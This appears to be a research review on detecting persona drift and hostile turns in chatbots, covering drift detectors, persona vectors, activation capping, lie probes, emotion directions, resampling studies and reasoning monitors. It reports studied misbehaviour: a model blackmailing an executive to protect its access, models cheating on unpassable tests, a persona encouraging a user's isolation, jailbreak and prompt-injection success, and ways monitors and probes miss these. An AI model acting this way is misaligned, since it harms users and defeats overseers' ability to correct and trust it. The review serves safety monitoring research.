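*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a detector meant to warn of drift in coding assistants before they reply. Drift here means that an assistant forgets the user's instructions, repeats mistakes the user has pointed out, or invents agreements with the user. But the detector scores the user's latest message, not the assistant's replies.

The method needs two lists of example sentences, one describing good practice and one describing mistakes. An embedding model turns each sentence, and the user's message, into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The program finds the three closest sentences on each list and computes

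score = mean similarity to the good examples − mean similarity to the bad examples.

For example, if the averages are 0.47 and 0.52, the score is −0.05. The program raises an alarm when the score is below −0.032 or when any single bad example is close enough to the message.

Wang tested this on 100 invented messages, half reflecting good practice and half reflecting lapses such as skipping checks or writing passwords into the code. The table shows how well each version separated the two halves.

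| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| General maxims, averaged into one vector | 0.51 |
| Examples rewritten as concrete first-person sentences | 0.79 |
| Three closest examples instead of one average | 0.79 |
| Embedding model that handles several languages | 0.84 |
| Ten more bad examples, based on errors in this test | 0.92 |

The largest gain came from rewriting the examples. The original list contained maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness", which don't resemble anything a user would type, so good and bad messages were about equally far from them. The new list described specific actions, such as checking a website's live address after an update. For the same reason, someone building a monitor for Gus should probably replace a principle like "never isolate the user" with sentences in which isolation would appear.

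Wang acknowledges that the final score of 0.92 is too high because the last ten examples came from mistakes on the test. The abstract gives 0.83 for messages from real sessions, but in the section on that test, Wang promises the results for later. The best uncontaminated figure with published details is therefore 0.84, on messages that Wang wrote. A list of generic bad-behavior keywords scored 0.75 with the same embedding model.

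None of these figures measures whether the assistant went on to misbehave, but a separate experiment gives some idea. Six models answered 20 messages of the bad kind, and a judge rated their replies from 0 to 1 on four kinds of caution, including whether they refused to destroy files. The program raised an alarm for 19 of the 20 messages. Adding the alarm's text to the prompt raised the average rating only from 0.83 to 0.84, so most of the alarms came before replies that were fairly good anyway. The one clear improvement was in resisting invented agreements, where the rating rose from 0.80 to 0.87.

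In Gus's case, comparing the user's messages with examples would not have shown that the persona was turning adversarial. The user's mention of a weekend trip to a sister's house was innocent, and the problem was the persona's response. Methods that try to predict drift from the user's message have the same limitation whenever that message contains no sign of it.

### Scores for staying in character

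Role-play researchers mostly look for characters who turn bland. *DynSess* (2026) uses a judge model to grade a whole session from 1 to 5, with deductions if a character slides into a generic AI tone, contradicts its own values or gives up its personality when provoked. A single grade can't show when the change happened, and it mixes style with values. Gus's ninth reply mentions the seedlings and sounds like a gardener, so a judge model that focused mainly on his voice might rate him perfectly consistent.

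*Persistent Personas?* graded every reply for knowledge, style and staying in character over more than 100 rounds. All three scores fell, and they did so faster when users gave the character practical tasks. The study also used software to find combinations of words that distinguished a character from the same model without one. For the boastful Gaston these included "Magnificent", while the plain model was more likely to write "As an AI". By the last round, the software found 41% fewer such differences. The models became more cautious as these characters faded, so treating loss of character as a sign of adversarial behavior would have raised a false alarm.

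This decline doesn't always occur. In the simulated stories of *ANIMASK* (2026), characters with an explicit description kept average scores between 87 and 96 out of 100, and scores did not fall in the typical run.

Other measures detect change but not its direction. *SPASM* (2026) asks a persona about its concerns, emotions and motivation before the conversation and again during it, then measures drift as the distance between the embeddings of the original and new answers. This covers more than tone, but the distance could grow by the same amount whether Gus became more affectionate or more resentful.

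Contradictions are easier to interpret. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a score that needs nothing beyond the persona's own lines. A judge *J* compares each reply *r* with every earlier one, and the score keeps only the worst match:

C = 1/(T − 1) × Σ min *J*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ₜ),

where the sum runs over replies 2 to T, and the minimum is over all replies *i* before reply *t*. This could catch the kind of inconsistency that a collapsing persona would show.

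The average can stay high after a sudden change, so it makes a poor alarm. If Gus's first eight replies fit together perfectly and the ninth contradicts them completely, he still scores 7/8, or 0.875. Tracking each new reply's worst match with any earlier reply would work better, but later replies are more likely to be flagged by mistake because they are compared with more earlier ones. If the judge wrongly sees a contradiction in 2% of pairs, independently each time, the 31st reply has about a 45% chance of being flagged even if the persona hasn't changed.

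Many role-play studies also contain few hostile turns to predict. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) had a judge grade 90,000 replies for harmfulness, negative emotion and other qualities. Three models answered the same 100 scripted users in their default style, a sarcastic one and a cold one. The fixed scripts make the styles easy to compare, but a scripted user can't react to an insult, so a quarrel can't build up between user and model. The researchers tested an openly harmful persona separately and kept its replies out of this collection.

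### Finding the message where a role slips

To measure how far in advance a warning sign appears, researchers need to know when the unwanted behavior began. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) come closer to identifying that point in *Echoing* than the other studies do. They had pairs of AI agents negotiate purchases such as hotel rooms and cars, and looked for cases where one agent took on the other's role. In one conversation, the customer's agent began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package to the hotel's agent, which accepted it. The customer's agent had stopped representing the customer, though it wasn't hostile.

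GPT-4o checked each completed conversation for such a slip and identified the first message that showed it. Its labels agreed with human reviewers 91% of the time on a sample of 150. Slips occurred in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the setting, typically after seven or more turns by the agents. Counting successful deals would have missed them, because the agents usually completed the purchase anyway.

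The judge had access to each conversation's outcome, so its accuracy doesn't measure how well it could have predicted the slip. The experiment could be adapted to test prediction, however, because the researchers ran each combination of models and instructions at least ten times. Where some runs slipped and others didn't, they could cut both kinds off at the same turn, just before the slip, and have a new judge identify which runs went on to slip.

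## Measuring persona drift from the model's internal activity

The software that generates Gus's replies computes activations for every word, so the company running it could record them and check whether they are moving toward hostility. This would be most useful if the activations changed while Gus still sounded friendly. A few experiments have found such a gap between activations and text, but most of the evidence suggests that activations give warning just before a bad reply, not several messages ahead.

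### How to find a direction for a trait

The usual method compares answers that show a trait with answers that don't. *Neural Transparency* (2025) applied it to a small Llama model:

1. Write pairs of system prompts, one telling the model to show a trait such as empathy and the other telling it to show the opposite.
2. Under both prompts, ask the model about situations that would bring out the trait.
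3. Rate each answer for the trait. Keep the answers to the first prompt that score above 50 and the answers to the second that score below 50.
4. Average the activations over the tokens of each answer, and then over all the answers of each kind.
5. Subtract the second average from the first.

The result is a direction for the trait, called a persona vector. The projection of a new answer says how far its activations *a* point along the direction *v*:

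projection = (*a* · *v*) / |*v*|,

where |*v*| is the length of *v*. In an invented example with two numbers instead of thousands, hostile answers average (5, 2) and friendly ones (1, −1). Subtracting gives *v* = (4, 3), which has length 5. An answer with activations (3, 1) has a projection of (12 + 3) / 5 = 3. The friendly average scores 0.2 and the hostile average 5.2, so this answer is slightly more than halfway to hostile.

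A direction might accompany a trait without influencing it. Researchers test for influence by steering, which means adding a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model writes. If adding more of the vector produces more of the trait, the direction has some causal role. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) steers models that play bargaining games and also measures projections.

The method needs answers that show the trait, and a model trained to refuse may not produce any. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that a vector from a related fine-tuned model can work in such cases. A company whose model never writes cruel answers on request might therefore have to take its cruelty vector from a related model that does.

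### Reading a trait before the answer

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, tested whether the projection can predict how strongly an answer will show a trait before the model writes it. They studied evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts), using some prompts that encouraged a trait and others that discouraged it. They took the projection at the last token before the answer, and a judge model then rated the answer for the trait. The correlations between projection and rating were between 0.75 and 0.83.

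Much of the correlation's strength came from differences between kinds of prompt, and the correlation was weaker among similar prompts. The projection can easily distinguish a model told to be cruel from one told to be kind, but this difference is already clear from the system prompt. Gus's system prompt is the same in the conversations that go wrong and the ones that don't, and the first eight replies are friendly in both. A monitor for Gus would have to detect small differences between similar contexts, where the method is less reliable.

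Even a perfect reading at this point would have a lead of zero, which is early enough to block the reply but too late to redirect the conversation before it.

### How far the persona is from the Assistant

Lu and colleagues looked for a measure that didn't require choosing a harmful trait in advance. They gave each of their 275 roles five system prompts and asked 240 questions under each prompt, for 1,200 answers per role. The questions were meant to bring out character; one asked how the model views people who take credit for others' work. After discarding answers that didn't fit the role, they averaged the activations for the rest to get a vector for each role. Their measure, the Assistant Axis, is the average activation for the default Assistant minus the average of the role vectors.

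The axis closely matches the main direction along which the roles differ. In all three models, one end has roles such as reviewer and consultant, and the other has more fantastical ones such as bard and ghost. A version of Gemma without post-training organized the roles in nearly the same way, so the distinction seems to come largely from pre-training.

To measure drift, Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in four kinds of conversation, with 100 conversations of each kind and up to 15 turns in each. All three tested models stayed close to the Assistant when users wanted help with coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. This happened whichever model played the user.

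The average projection over 100 conversations declined fairly smoothly across the turns, but individual conversations may not have, so a monitor might not have much time to react. If every persona dropped suddenly, each at a random turn between 1 and 15, the average would still fall in a nearly straight line. Individual case studies do show gradual declines, but the researchers selected those to illustrate drift.

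In one conversation, a simulated user told Qwen 3 32B about a traumatic experience and became more and more isolated. Qwen offered to listen "without judgment", supported the user's plan to go off-grid, and finally promised to stay forever when the user said they would never talk to anyone else. The projection fell during the conversation, but Qwen's replies also got steadily worse, and the study doesn't measure whether the projection would have triggered an alarm before a careful reader noticed the problem.

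### The latest message and the previous position

Lu and colleagues then asked what determines a model's position on the axis. They used a small embedding model to turn 15,000 user messages into vectors, and fitted a regression to predict the position of the reply to each message. The regression explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the reply's position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in the change from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). They concluded that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message, and much less on its previous position.

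Messages that asked for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept the model close to the Assistant persona. The model moved away from it when users shared painful feelings, asked for writing in a particular voice, or demanded to know what being an AI is like, as in one message that complained the model was "still hedging".

If this conclusion is right, a reply far from the Assistant is a poor sign that the next will be even further away, unless the user keeps sending the same kind of message. A monitor could estimate the reply's position as soon as the user's message arrives, which gives a lead of zero turns. To get a lead of one or more turns, it would have to predict what the user will write next, perhaps by simulating the conversation as Kim and colleagues did for Reddit.

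The two figures don't fully prove the conclusion, though. If the position depended only on the latest message, which explains 65% of it, and the effects of neighboring messages had a correlation of 0.55, the message would explain about the observed 10% of the change. But a model whose position also depended partly on its previous position could produce similar figures, because users' messages are partly reactions to the model's earlier replies. A better test would predict each position from the latest message and the previous position together.

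The high R² may also come partly from differences between topics. A message about database errors is easy to tell from one about grief, and the two kinds of conversation have very different average positions. The overall R² doesn't measure how well the messages predict position among therapy-like conversations alone, which could matter more for a companion app.

Still, the result is encouraging for text-only monitors. The embedding model received only the user's words, so a monitor could have estimated much of the internal measurement in these conversations without the activations. The monitor would have helped less with Gus, since a message about a weekend trip to a sister's house looks like ordinary small talk.

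### When distance leads to harm

Measuring distance from the Assistant is useful for monitoring only if greater distance makes harm more likely. To test this, Lu and colleagues combined their 275 roles with ten harmless questions to create 2,750 opening exchanges. They then continued each opening with each of 440 harmful requests, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack, in separate conversations. The projection in the first exchange correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second, with coefficients of 0.39 to 0.52.

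This gives one turn of warning, but the correlation is only moderate. Squaring it shows that the projection accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in harm. A large part of the rest depends on which role the model is playing. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A text-only monitor that read the role's name would have identified the demon as the greater risk.

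The experiment also supplied a harmful request every time, so it measures how vulnerable a persona is to such requests, not how often one turns hostile by itself, as Gus did.

The projection is better at identifying safe conversations than unsafe ones. Models near the Assistant end of the axis very rarely gave harmful answers, so a company could use the projection to decide which conversations need closer attention. This would work for a general chatbot, where most conversations are probably near that end. On a companion app, the model is already playing a character, so the projection might not rule out many conversations.

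A model can also return to the Assistant persona after drifting away from it. Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it complied with several unethical requests. The user then asked ordinary questions, including how a hobby trader should do research. The projection returned to the Assistant's usual range, and Qwen refused the next harmful request, for a fake passport, in half of the repeated runs. This counts against Nardo's claim that a villain persona, once revealed, never changes back to a friendly one.

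### Holding the persona in place

Instead of raising an alarm, a system can correct the activations directly. Lu and colleagues call their method activation capping. At each token, it replaces the activations *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0),

where *v* is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If τ is 5 and the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the projection is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3*v* and raises the projection to 5.

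The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of projections in their collection of role-play and Assistant answers, which is close to the Assistant's average. They applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers at once and to 16 of Llama's 80. On 1,100 jailbreak prompts that assign a harmful persona, the cap reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. They chose the settings by comparing results on the same kinds of tests, so the reduction may be somewhat smaller on new ones.

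Many attacks still succeeded. Without capping, the jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Even from the lower figure, a 60% reduction leaves a success rate of about 26%.

Capping doesn't need advance warning because it acts on each word as the model writes. When the researchers replayed the conversation with the isolated user, the capped model still offered support but encouraged contact with other people. The capped broker stayed in his role and suggested legal alternatives. These results are promising for companion apps, although a cap set for the Assistant might also make Gus sound less like a gardener. The cap also restrains the angel and demon personas equally if they are equally far from the Assistant.

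### Movement that isn't a warning

Models also change with their users in harmless ways. In *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI*, Gemma 2 27B had 2,940 conversations with simulated users who had contrasting personalities, such as ironic and diplomatic. Its activations moved toward the user's style, with gaps of 3.4 to 6.4 standard deviations between the contrasting groups. With neutral users, the topic alone explained 53% to 64% of the variation in the model's traits. A monitor that treated any large movement as a warning would raise an alarm whenever a sarcastic user made Gus more sarcastic. Text features and a judge model supported the same shifts, so they could also be found without reading the activations.

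Personas can also move toward the Assistant, as the fading characters in *Persistent Personas?* did. *Tracing the Persona Circuit* suggests that this often happens because the internal signal for the character is too weak to overcome the default. If Gus faded this way, his projection on the Assistant Axis would rise. A monitor that flagged any departure from his normal position would then raise a false alarm, while one that flagged only falls would not.

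One reason for this pull may be that a character never fully replaces the Assistant. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 4B with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many features, each ideally standing for one concept. The model played a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy. At the three depths they examined, these characters shared 30, 44 and 24 features with the Assistant, while characters in stories the model wrote shared only 1, 7 and 4.

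They also found features that separate immersed writing, as in role-play and fiction, from the Assistant's usual detached manner. These features sometimes activated in ordinary chats when the user expressed strong emotion, and the Assistant became theatrical. Gemma changed immediately, whereas Llama 3.1 8B changed over several turns. A monitor could therefore get several turns of warning in one model and none in another. Both models are small, and theatrical behavior isn't necessarily harmful.

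### Whether a role-playing model represents its lines as true

If an adversarial persona deceives the user, a direction in the model's activations that tracks truth might expose it. To find such a direction, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations, to distinguish true statements from false ones. The probe helps only if the model still represents the persona's false claims as false.

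Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with 15 historical personas, such as Darwin. They measured how strongly the model represented certain false claims as true. These claims were accepted in the persona's time, such as that light travels through an invisible "aether". On their scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. They also had the model make such claims, then told it that many experts disagree.

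The study compared three kinds of further training on Llama 3.3 70B. The first used answers written in character. The second, called Open Character Training, also trained the model on the character's descriptions of itself. The third used bad medical advice to produce emergent misalignment, a broad hostility that training on insecure code can also cause.

| Training | Shift toward "true" | Claims defended when challenged |
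|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | +0.05 | 14% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% |

(The misaligned model's shift is for claims such as denials of historical atrocities, and its defense rate covers a wider set of false claims.)

Ordinary role-play or a system prompt alone thus barely changed what the model represented as true. Training that changed the model more deeply caused a larger shift. This suggests that if Gus told a factual lie in character, the probe might still detect from the activations that it was false. But the probe couldn't test his claim that the sister has never liked the user, because the model has no information about the sister.

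### Probes that follow the wrong thing

Existing lie detectors don't reliably pick up this signal. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests probes on models answering questions as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In the first test, the false answers came after the character's system prompt and the true ones after an ordinary assistant prompt. Most probes did well, but they could have been detecting the prompt. The second test therefore put both answers after the character's prompt. The table gives AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B.

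| Training of the probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Statements made under instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| New probe, with examples where following instructions means being wrong | 0.98 | 0.98 |

A score below 0.5 means the probe usually rated the false answer as more truthful than the true one. Some probes seem to have learned to detect disobedience instead of lying. In another test, the model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The answer "(13)" was correct but broke the instruction by using the wrong brackets, while "[11]" was incorrect but used the right ones. Nearly all the existing probes favored "[11]". A monitor with this fault could miss a persona that lies as instructed and raise an alarm about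 one that breaks character to tell the truth.

The new probe solves the problem in these tests, but they were all single exchanges, and longer conversations may be harder. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed conversations to Gemma 3 27B and tracked a direction in its internal activity that separated true from false answers. In one conversation, the model spoke of the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. By the end, the direction still worked for basic science questions, but it had reversed for questions about chakras. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the direction flipped back and forth as each side spoke.

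This seems to conflict with Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that role-play hardly affects the representation of truth. The results may differ because of how openly the model is pretending. A prompt to play Darwin explicitly assigns a role, whereas the chakra conversation leads the model step by step into making claims as itself. Lampinen and colleagues found much weaker changes after science fiction stories, where the pretense was also explicit. The studies also measured different things. Sturgeon and colleagues mostly placed statements in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues tested the model's own yes-or-no answers.

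If the explanation is right, probes would be most reliable for villains that users ask for, and least reliable for personas that slide into deception over a long chat. The new probe's training might not prevent this, because Lampinen and colleagues also trained their direction on examples where the model was told to give wrong answers, and it still reversed.

Directions for other traits may have the same weakness. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracted vectors for traits such as assertiveness while models played different characters. The direction for each trait changed with the character, and some probes worked better than others. A company monitoring Gus for hostility should therefore probably build the direction from Gus's own friendly and hostile replies, not from the Assistant's.

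### When the activations change and the text stays calm

Anthropic's work on emotion concepts provides the clearest cases of activations containing something that the text doesn't. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, and used the activations to find a direction for each emotion. They stress that these directions don't imply that the model feels anything.

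The researchers gave the model programming tasks whose tests it couldn't pass honestly, and counted how often it cheated. It cheated about 5% of the time when they steered it strongly away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when they steered it strongly toward "desperate". In one task, the model steered toward "desperate" wrote a shortcut that worked only for the kind of numbers used in the tests, and its explanation showed no clear sign of desperation or any other emotion. Steering away from "calm" also increased cheating, but it left traces in the text, such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT."

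So an internal state can make bad behavior more likely without changing the tone of the text. However, the researchers induced that state themselves, and it is unknown how often such a state arises on its own without affecting the tone. A reader could also have noticed the shortcut in the code.

In a second case, which didn't involve steering, an early version of the model played Alex, an email assistant that learned an executive was about to restrict its access and was having an affair. Alex sent the executive a carefully worded, professional email that amounted to blackmail. The "desperate" projection was high while the model planned the email. Before writing it, the model also reasoned in a scratchpad about the urgency of the situation and the need to act. The scratchpad would have given a text-only monitor a plain warning, although the email itself was calm.

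For a companion like Gus, the dangerous emotion may be a positive one. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model toward "loving", it became more sycophantic. When a user said that their paintings predicted disasters, the steered model called this a gift, whereas the unsteered model suggested coincidence. A monitor that checked only for anger would miss a persona that harms the user by being too supportive.

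The emotion directions mostly follow the emotion relevant to the words that the model is reading or about to write, and they also don't seem to record a lasting mood. Sofroniew and colleagues searched for a direction that would reveal a character's unexpressed emotion throughout a conversation. Their best candidate worked on the test dialogues, but in ordinary text it picked out passages with little emotional content. The model might still store such information in a form that this method can't find. No known measurement would show hidden resentment building up during Gus's eight friendly replies.

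Emotion projections measured at the last token before an answer predict the projections in the answer better than those measured at the end of the user's message. In a test with eight prompts, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.59 respectively. The model had therefore computed a good deal about the tone of its answer before writing the first word.

A reading taken before the model answers doesn't determine what the answer will be. Sofroniew and colleagues ran six versions of the blackmail scenario 50 times each. The "desperate" projection before the answer tended to be higher for the versions that led to more blackmail, but it was the same in all 50 runs of any one version because the preceding text was identical. In one scenario, the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. A perfect reading before the answer could have revealed that risk, but those runs diverged from the other 78% only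 after the model had started to write.

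## How late the turn is decided within a single answer

The blackmail took shape only after the model started to write. To catch a similar reversal in Gus's ninth reply, a monitor would have to read the reply, and any reasoning before it, as the model writes them.

### Cutting an answer and letting the model finish it

To find out when an answer changes course, researchers use resampling, the method that Wagner and colleagues applied to detective stories. They cut the answer at several points, generate many continuations from each, and count how often the original outcome returns. Suppose Gus's ninth reply begins, "A weekend at your sister's, then. You know she has never liked you." The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

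| Text kept | Hostile continuations |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% |
| A weekend at your sister's, then. | 2% |
| A weekend at your sister's, then. You know she | 10% |
| A weekend at your sister's, then. You know she has never | 90% |

After the first sentence, even a monitor with a perfect model of the system could only assign the reply a 2% chance of turning hostile. An alarm at that point would be wrong 49 times out of 50. The 2% figure might still be useful if the usual risk is 0.01%, because the company could check the reply more closely.

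The 2% is an average over everything the model might write next, so at most about 1 run in 45 can jump to a point where 90% of continuations are hostile (0.02 / 0.9 ≈ 0.022).

At the word "never", the monitor could predict the insult with fair confidence. If the software delayed the text by a few words, the user would not yet have seen the insult.

### Why an outcome can depend on a few words

*Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation for such jumps. It treats a language model's output as a mixture of sub-populations, such as safe and harmful answers, similar to Nardo's mixture of characters. A critical window is the stretch of text over which the model's possible answers narrow from a larger group to a smaller group within it. For Gus, the larger group could be all his replies to the message about the sister, and the smaller group the hostile ones.

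Their main theorem describes what happens when someone takes an answer from the smaller group, cuts off its end and resamples. It has two conditions:

- What remains looks almost the same whether it came from the smaller group or the larger one.
- What remains is still enough to tell the larger group from all other answers.

Li and colleagues measure these differences by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the first distance is at most ε and the second is at least 1 − ε², the resampled answers differ from the larger group by at most

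ε · (1 + max(1, *W*) / √2),

where *W* is the weight of all other answers divided by the weight of the larger group. With ε = 0.05 and *W* no greater than 1, the bound is about 0.085. The new answers are then nearly a random draw from the larger group, and the hostility of the original is mostly gone.

The same distance limits what a monitor can learn from the text before the window. If an opening is equally likely to come from either group, a monitor can identify the group correctly at most (1 + *d*)/2 of the time, where *d* is the distance between the groups. At a distance of 0.05, that is 52.5%.

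The theorem is very general because its proof assumes nothing about what the answers contain, only that each cut removes information from the text. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that any cut meets both conditions, or that the window is short. One of the paper's examples has a short window only because it assumes that safe and harmful answers split suddenly. The answers are indistinguishable up to some point and almost completely different *k* tokens later, so the window is *k* tokens long.

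In another example, the change can be slower. A strong problem-solver steps toward the solution with probability 0.5 + Δ, and a weak one with probability 0.5 − Δ. The window's length is proportional to 1/Δ², however long the whole answer is, so halving Δ makes the window four times as long. A long, gradual window would suit a monitor much better.

### How often the odds jump in real answers

Li and colleagues mention Gemini's abrupt threat to a student as one motivation, but their experiments involved no personas. In the first, Llama-3.1-8B filled in five blanks, each with a choice such as "Pirate" or "Ninja". The chance that resampling would reproduce the original choices jumped exactly where each choice appeared in the text. This confirms the theory in a case where the window's location was obvious in advance.

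The second experiment used seven sets of math and reasoning questions. The researchers cut each answer at several points, generated 100 continuations from each point, and counted a critical window wherever the chance of reaching the original final answer rose by more than 50 percentage points between neighboring cuts. On competition math problems, windows appeared in 42% of Llama's answers, 30% of Phi-3's and 17% of Qwen2.5's. Most answers had no window, even though one wrong step in math can invalidate the steps after it. Answers with windows were also less accurate, perhaps partly because hard questions cause both uncertainty and mistakes.

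In an earlier study, *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) resampled GPT-3.5's answers at every token and also tried each alternative token that had at least a 5% chance. For one question about an actress, the most likely answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia", the first name of a different actress. Nearly all continuations after that gave the wrong answer. In a math problem, the likely answer changed at an opening parenthesis.

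The experiment covered 30 examples of each of seven tasks. Abrupt changes appeared in 63% of answers to a letter puzzle and 43% of answers to exam questions, but in only two of the 30 short stories (7%). Story writing is the closest of these tasks to playing Gus, but two stories are a small number to judge from, and the story prompt allowed only two endings.

That low figure covers only the path the model actually took in each story. Bigelow and colleagues estimate that a fresh run had, on average, only a 27% chance of getting through a story without drawing a token that would have changed the odds sharply. Other endings were therefore often possible, even where the odds never jumped along the original path. Nobody in either study resampled a persona's turn, so these results don't show whether a hostile Gus is possible in the same way.

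### How much is still open when the model starts to write

Resampling can also measure how much of an outcome depends on the text before the answer. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, did this for prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model will read, such as an email). They restarted simulated tasks from the point where the model first saw the hidden instruction, ran each four or eight times, and recorded whether the model obeyed.

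If *p*(*s*) is the chance of obeying in situation *s*, and *ȳ* is the average over all situations, the share of the variation that the situation accounts for is

*V* = Var[*p*(*s*)] / (*ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*)).

If a fifth of situations always lead to obedience and the rest never do, *V* is 1 and a perfect monitor could predict every outcome. If every situation leads to obedience a fifth of the time, *V* is 0 and even a perfect monitor couldn't tell in advance which runs will end in obedience.

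Jia and colleagues tested models that can write out reasoning before they act. For Qwen3-8B, *V* was 0.91 with reasoning off and 0.62 with it on, so a good deal of the outcome was decided during the reasoning. To see when it was decided, they cut the reasoning off partway and resampled from there. In simulated banking tasks, the first 30% of the reasoning fixed 36% of the remaining variation, the first half fixed 55%, and the first 70% fixed 62%. On average, the outcome was settled gradually, although individual runs may have changed abruptly at different points.

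The figure of 0.91 is encouraging for a monitor that reads the conversation before the persona replies, when the persona doesn't write out its reasoning. However, the situations differed in how easily they led the model to obey, whereas Gus's friendly conversations may all look much alike. Obeying a hidden instruction also isn't the same as becoming hostile.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that the outcome was settled much earlier when four reasoning models answered or refused requests. A probe on the activations at the first reasoning token predicted refusals with AUROC scores of 0.84 to 0.95. The token itself was close to useless as a predictor. After a fifth of the reasoning, different continuations rarely led to different outcomes. The average of 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of continuations that ended in refusal, was below 0.2,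 about the value for a 95-to-5 split.

The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Ri and colleagues averaged over all their requests, many of which probably led to the same outcome every time. Jia and colleagues' figures for partial reasoning cover only situations where repeated runs had different outcomes. A probe can score well across different requests by detecting which ones the model tends to refuse, but that wouldn't help it distinguish between runs of the same request.

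Even so, early activations can contain information that the first words of the reasoning don't. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes tell from the activations, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would use a software tool. When they changed the choice by steering the activations, the reasoning often justified the new choice.

### When the written reasoning misleads

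A monitor that reads the reasoning can be wrong because the outcome is still undecided or because it misinterprets the text. Jia and colleagues distinguished these causes by estimating the best score any monitor could achieve from the same partial reasoning. Two weaker monitors, including GPT-4o, scored clearly below that estimate in all 15 comparisons. Three stronger ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did so in only 3 of 18. The researchers had given these monitors the hidden instruction, which a live monitor wouldn't have.

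Another monitor worked without that help. It had the model continue from the partial reasoning four times and asked GPT-5 whether the resulting actions followed a planted instruction. Its performance was never clearly below the ceiling. Kim and colleagues' simulated Reddit comments worked in a similar way.

Older monitors did much worse on harmful requests. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tested whether a model's reasoning predicts if its final answer will be safe. The table gives F1 scores for recognizing safe answers from s1.1-7B, a small reasoning model.

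| Monitor | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Guessing at the base rate | 27 |
| Text classifier trained for the task | 44 |
| GPT-4.1-nano reading the reasoning | 52 |
| Classifier for harmful text | 52 |
| Probe on the activations | 69 |

In one example, the model wrote that a request was illegal and that it shouldn't answer, and then answered it. People also had trouble, and graduate students who had studied labeled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they had picked up on irrelevant features such as length. The probe needed about half of the reasoning to become reliable.

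Jia and colleagues' probes, by contrast, detected the outcome no earlier than text classifiers. Jia and colleagues compared runs that started from the same situation, so recognizing a risky request couldn't help the probe. Probes may therefore have a smaller advantage over text classifiers when a monitor must distinguish two conversations that look equally friendly.

The share of unsafe answers that follow reasoning rated safe varies widely. It was 5% and 15% in two sets of results from *SafeChain* (2025), and 36% to 66% for the five models in *Think in Safety* (2025), all of which can also read images. A monitor that looked only for harmful reasoning would have missed these answers. It would also have raised false alarms, because 39% of the unsafe reasoning in the first *SafeChain* set led to a safe answer.

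A fictional framing can produce the same mismatch. In an example from *Chain of Risk* (2026), a request was framed as content for a game. The model's reasoning looked fairly harmless, but its answer contained harmful recipes that would work outside the game. A monitor for a role-playing persona would encounter such requests all the time.

Alarming sentences in a model's reasoning may have little effect on whether it reaches a bad outcome. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took reasoning that had led four models to blackmail, removed individual ideas and resampled. Removing sentences that formed a plan affected the outcome more than removing statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which hardly changed it.

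Such statements could still be a useful warning sign even if they don't cause the blackmail, but the researchers can't tell from this experiment, because they started only from reasoning that ended in blackmail.

Macar and colleagues also studied hints that pushed a model toward a wrong exam answer without appearing in its reasoning. They copied growing portions of that reasoning into a prompt that lacked the hint. The wrong answer usually became more likely gradually, with no single sentence responsible. A monitor that checks each sentence separately could miss a bias that builds up this way.

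### Stopping an answer partway through

If Gus's software doesn't write any reasoning, a monitor has only the reply to check. A streaming guard is a program that rates the reply token by token and can stop it before the end. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes one trained on 29,000 prompts and answers with labels on individual tokens. It stops an answer only after counting a set number of harmful tokens, so some harmful text always appears first.

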